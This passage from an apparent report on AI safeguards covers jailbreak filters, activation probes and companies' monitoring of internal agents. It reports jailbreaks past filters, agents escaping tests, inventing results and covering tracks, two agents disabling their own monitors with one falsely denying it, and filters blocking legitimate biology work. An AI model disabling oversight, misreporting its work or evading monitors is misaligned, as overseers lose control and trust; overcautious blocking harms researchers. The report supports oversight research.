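On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testing, the probe alone did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining it with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe uses different information from the text classifiers, and its scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two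 text classifiers' scores were with each other. Jha found little benefit in mixing monitors from different model families, but those monitors all used the same text.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their scores. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic without acting on the results. It would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent to the classifier.

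### One request among a million tokens

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, its scores get only about 0.01% of the weight in that average. Using the highest scores avoids this dilution, but then every harmless token is another chance for a false alarm, just as every action is in a long agent session. The researchers chose to calculate a weighted average for each run of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest one.

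| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe, highest token scores | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
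| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |

The chosen probe did about as well on these tests as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations it used, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent only the uncertain cases to Flash had a lower error score than Flash alone, using the researchers' weighting of errors, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The best methods' uncertainty ranges overlap, so their order is not settled. The work has informed the probes Google now runs in its public Gemini services.

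The chosen probe did worse in other tests, missing 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised. Flash, which read the text, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A small filter guarding a large model

Like other real-time checks, a text filter is usually a smaller model than the one it guards. Anthropic's 2026 system uses a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 to protect the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker can get past such a filter with a request that the larger model understands and the smaller one doesn't. In the Gemini results, the weaker model, Flash Lite, missed 55% of the long attacks, while Flash missed only 6%. Attackers also look for requests that nobody thought to include in the classifier's training examples.

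However, disguising a request also tends to confuse the larger model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32% with one kind of disguise and 49% with another. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Probes partly overcome the difference in ability. If the large model has worked out what a disguised request means, its activations probably contain that meaning, so the probe does not have to work it out again. This would explain why a simple formula nearly matched a classifier built from Haiku. But the probe still has to learn from limited examples which activations matter. The Gemini probe used Flash's activations, yet it missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did when Flash read the text. The activations may have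 contained relevant information that the probe could not use.

Outside testers have also found gaps in companies' filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past them. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

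Anthropic argues that this gap was minor because the bypass gave access to routine defensive security work, and eight other models could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

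### Watching accounts as well as messages

A filter that misses some attacks can still be useful if the failed attempts reveal the attacker. OpenAI says it protects against cyber misuse in several layers, by training the model to refuse, running classifiers on the service, and working offline to detect and disrupt misuse. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that use the model's activations. For biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a cascade in which a fast first stage decides only whether content is about biology, and a classifier that needs more compute then checks the content that is.

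The next layer acts on the account. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of an OpenAI post, OpenAI may disable a ChatGPT account, ban the same person's other accounts, and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers, so they measure only the model's own refusals.

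Suppose a filter has a 95% chance of catching each of an attacker's attempts, independently of the others, and the company closes an account at the fifth flag. The attacker has a 23% chance of getting at least one answer before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 92%, so it matters whether the company can recognise that the same person is behind all ten. But many harmful projects need dozens of good answers.

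Enforcement works best against people who have to experiment on the service. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else leaves no trail of failed attempts and may use it only a few times. Anthropic therefore wants the industry to rate jailbreaks partly by how easily others could get them.

### Who gets blocked

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which few users would notice. But refusals concentrate in certain fields. If biology made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal, 5% of biology requests would be refused.

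Some developers accept this deliberately. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request at 50, a missed attack at 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security request at 2. They reasoned that attacks are rare and that occasionally flagging a security request is tolerable. Their chosen probe flags 6.7% of harmless requests that resemble attacks. A security researcher who sends 100 of these would get about seven flags, enough to lose the account under the five-flag rule above. A company that enforces by counting flags therefore needs a person to review accounts, or some other way to recognise researchers.

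Anthropic also deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter doesn't reach anything dangerous. But the margin hinders people doing legitimate work, as OpenAI's filters hindered the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

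In biology, the margin at first covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries redirected to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. This cut redirected biology requests by about 85%, mostly in everyday health and educational questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

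Users of Fable 5 know when a biology question is sent to another model, but the limits on its help with developing advanced language models were originally hidden. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised and made these limits visible after complaints, and had warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden limits are particularly bad for researchers, who may mistake a filtered answer for the best the model can do.

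A more accurate filter would help only up to a point, because a defender and an attacker may send the same request, so companies also try to establish who is asking. Anthropic gives selected security partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and has a verification programme for life scientists. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for cybersecurity. Researchers without an institution may find it harder to qualify for these schemes.

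### The November 2026 release pause

In August, Anthropic argued that its broad biology filter let it release Fable 5 sooner, because waiting for a better one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By November, it had decided to wait for a better filter before releasing its next models.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei discloses that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

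The passage gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filters missed too many dangerous requests or blocked too many harmless ones. A more capable model can do more damage when a filter misses something, so its developer should block requests even when harm is less likely. Unless the filter improves, this means refusing more legitimate work, until whole subjects are unavailable, as biology was in June. A developer that won't accept either kind of error has to improve the filter or hold back the model.

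## What outsiders have found about monitoring inside AI companies

The monitors that AI companies run on their own agents are much harder for outsiders to examine than those in public products. Anyone with an account can try to get past a chatbot's filter, and several outside groups have tested the real-time check in Claude Code. The companies' own agents write code, run experiments and help train new models. They often run on models that the public cannot use, and their transcripts stay inside the company. Outsiders mostly know what the company chooses to publish, though in 2026 several companies began to give assessors access.

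### From the agent's act to a person's response

Catching a bad run takes more than a good monitor. The company has to be monitoring that agent in the first place. The monitor then has to flag the run, any later filters have to keep the flag, and a human reviewer has to recognise what happened. Take 100 bad runs and these invented rates:

| Step | Rate | Runs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers the run | 95% | 95 |
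| The monitor flags it | 85% | 81 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 90% | 73 |
| A reviewer recognises the problem | 80% | 58 |

The end-to-end detection rate is the product of the four rates, 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 58%. The company therefore misses 42% of all bad runs, although the monitor misses only 15% of the ones it reads. A perfect monitor would raise the total only to 68%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 73%. The company has to measure each rate on the runs that got through the previous step.

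Someone also has to act in time. If that happens in half of the recognised cases, the company prevents harm in only 29 of the 100 runs.

### What the companies publish about themselves

GovAI looked for published evidence about offline monitoring of agents inside AI companies and knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had released any. It concluded that outsiders cannot judge from this evidence how well the monitoring works overall. Anthropic's figure is the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flag, which corresponds to the 85% in the example. It does not measure the other three rates.

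OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case employees had reported, but it is hard to infer from this what share of all bad runs the monitor catches. Suppose 20 of 100 bad runs are obvious, and employees report only obvious ones. A monitor that catches those 20 and a quarter of the other 80 will flag every reported case with a recall of 40%.

GovAI makes five recommendations, and together they would fill in most of the chain:

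| What GovAI asks companies to do | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment | The 95% |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 85% × 90%, or 76.5% |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | The 80% |
| Report the delay between an attack and its detection | Whether anyone could have acted in time |
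| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Whether the second and third figures apply to real attacks |

The breakdown by type of deployment matters because a company could monitor 99% of its agents' outputs and still leave out the few agents that have access to its training runs. The third figure is probably the most awkward to measure honestly, because reviewers who know that a test is under way will read more carefully. The company would have to add synthetic transcripts to their normal queue without telling them.

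None of the five covers the false positive rate, so a company could improve the second figure by sending reviewers far more transcripts. The reviewers would then tire and escalate fewer of the real cases, which should lower the third figure, so readers would need to see both. Publishing a detailed account of coverage would also show a dishonest employee, or an agent that can search the web, where monitoring is thinnest, so a company might reasonably prefer to show that part only to an outside assessor.

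### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month from 16 February 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could release. METR also wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

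METR's main question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Monitoring comes under opportunity because it affects whether an attempt would succeed.

To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from published documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. The Decoder counts 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover tracks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

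The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Part of the evidence came from a separate exercise, initiated by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which a METR researcher worked inside the company for weeks and played a misbehaving agent. The researcher got past existing monitors with modest effort.

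METR nevertheless judged that the models of the time would find this very hard. The most capable models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and information about their architecture convinced METR that they could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning in any other way. An agent plotting against its monitor would therefore have to write down its plan, and a monitor could read it. A researcher can plan privately, but METR thinks Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR also found agents noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering.

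Overall, it concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

The argument from visible reasoning holds only if the company monitors the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and if that reasoning continues to reveal what the agent is doing. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which is mildly reassuring. But by September 2026, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI tested its newer model, Astra, and found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought could reveal about potential misbehaviour. METR's comparison also had only one researcher working against the monitors, whereas the agents in the July attack shared what they learned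 with hundreds of others.

METR wrote in May that rogue deployments would probably become much harder to stop within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The July attack fits METR's distinction between hiding from monitors and hiding from an investigation. The agents made little effort to hide from people, but they continued for days because nobody was yet investigating them as attackers.

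### What METR agreed to in return for access

METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. A company with poor monitoring would have had the most reason to leave, so the four may not be typical of the industry.

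Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note in the text.

METR adds that its need for good relations with the companies also affected smaller decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices are understandable, but a customer or regulator cannot tell from the report which of the four companies has the worst monitoring, and that company may be the most likely source of the next incident.

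METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. If anything, companies would have wanted to remove evidence that made their monitoring look bad, so the finding that monitors could fail is fairly safe. The finding that agents could not have hidden a large operation is less safe, because a company could have withheld a counterexample.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Real incidents test the whole monitoring process at once, including the people at the end of it. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first batch. These reports and outsiders' own discoveries give some idea of which steps failed.

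In the Hugging Face attack, the failure came after an alert had reached staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to signs that OpenAI had before the break-in, including the June alert, which staff investigated but did not consider a reason to stop the test. A better monitor would have made no difference to that alert. Shepparton News quotes the company's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Decoder notes that once the attack had begun, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible.

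OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. It found more occasions when agents had broken out of their intended containment during internal tests, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, which cites Reuters. Much of the evidence was presumably in the company's logs already, so either the monitors had not flagged it or nobody had followed up the flags. What OpenAI should fix depends largely on which of these happened.

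Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been active since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of this in early September. OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks by then, and said it had kept quiet because the incident resembled others it had already disclosed.

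A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported agent activity on 12 more websites. Some of the evidence was on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' queries, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). If OpenAI took months to notice a critical incident, its monitoring failed, but if it noticed within a day and took months to tell anyone, its monitoring may have worked well. GovAI's fourth recommendation would let outsiders determine which happened.

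Published figures for how long incidents take to detect also tend to be too low. An incident from September that takes a year to find cannot appear in a report published that October, so the recent incidents in the report are the ones found quickly. The average delay will rise as slower discoveries are reported.

Incidents that outsiders find are especially useful for judging a company's monitoring, because the company did not select them. If outsiders found ten incidents and the company's monitors had already caught six, that would suggest an end-to-end detection rate of about 60% for incidents of that kind. OpenAI apparently knew about the German wiki incident before the researchers published, and did not know about the Hugging Face incident before Hugging Face did, but two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Outsiders also see only incidents that touch their own systems, so they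 would not notice an agent that quietly altered an experiment inside OpenAI.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) and *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (AFP, 2026) describe two cases, reported by OpenAI on 20 October, in which agents affected coverage, the first step of the chain. In one, on 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched Slack, a workplace chat app, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts as well.

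In the other case, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was moving a program and removed the program's monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the programmer it had not done so. AFP dates the removal to 6 October, while ABC News says it was discovered that day, so the monitor may have been missing for longer. ABC News does not report how OpenAI found either case. OpenAI published both within about two weeks, much sooner than it published the critical incidents.

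Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took a routine instruction as permission to weaken them. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code makes a similar mistake when it interprets a user's consent too broadly. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation and is building tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Persistence alone doesn't easily explain the false denial, though an agent may also misreport its own work because it has lost track of what it did.

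Knowing the motive helps predict what such agents will do next, but it makes little difference to detection, because nobody is reading the later transcripts once the monitor is gone. AFP also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

If some agents remove the monitor as part of what they do wrong, a company that monitors 95% of runs will miss far more than 5% of the bad ones. Measuring coverage only once, at setup, will not reveal this. The company has to keep comparing the agents it is running with the agents whose records are arriving, which ordinary software can do without relying on the agents' own reports. It also has to prevent agents from turning off the monitor, and OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable.

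### Assessors inside the companies

The public knows about most of these cases because OpenAI chose to report them or because traces happened to be visible from outside. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and he called for broader laws. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work on their premises.

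Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Assessors used to test a finished model shortly before its release. This could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model also does not show whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, or how staff respond when something looks wrong.

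Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

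A company's redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside review, even when the reviewer has the right to publish. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than monitoring. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

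METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who sees only the conclusion cannot judge whether another assessor would have interpreted the evidence differently. The same problem could arise with monitoring, because a company has a good reason to withhold exactly how its monitors fail. That reason applies much less to the overall rates that GovAI asks for, since knowing that reviewers recognise 80% of attacks does not help anyone carry out an attack that they would miss.

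OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

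METR's part of the pilot is the most relevant to monitoring. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR will have the run's transcripts and monitoring records, and will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. By comparing the transcripts with the records, METR could estimate the monitors' recall on real misbehaviour instead of synthetic attacks, though only for cases that its own searches can find. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, after an earlier stress test.

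Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the team's questions, including whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but it is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

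OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. The rule about employees will probably matter most for findings about how people responded after a monitor flagged something. Transcripts and monitoring records show what the monitor flagged, but an assessor who wants to know why the staff on call let a test continue has to ask them.

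Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrowest arrangement in the most detail. Transluce staff will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for deception and similar behaviour. They will see unedited chains of thought and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

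Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on such a model, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public about them. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
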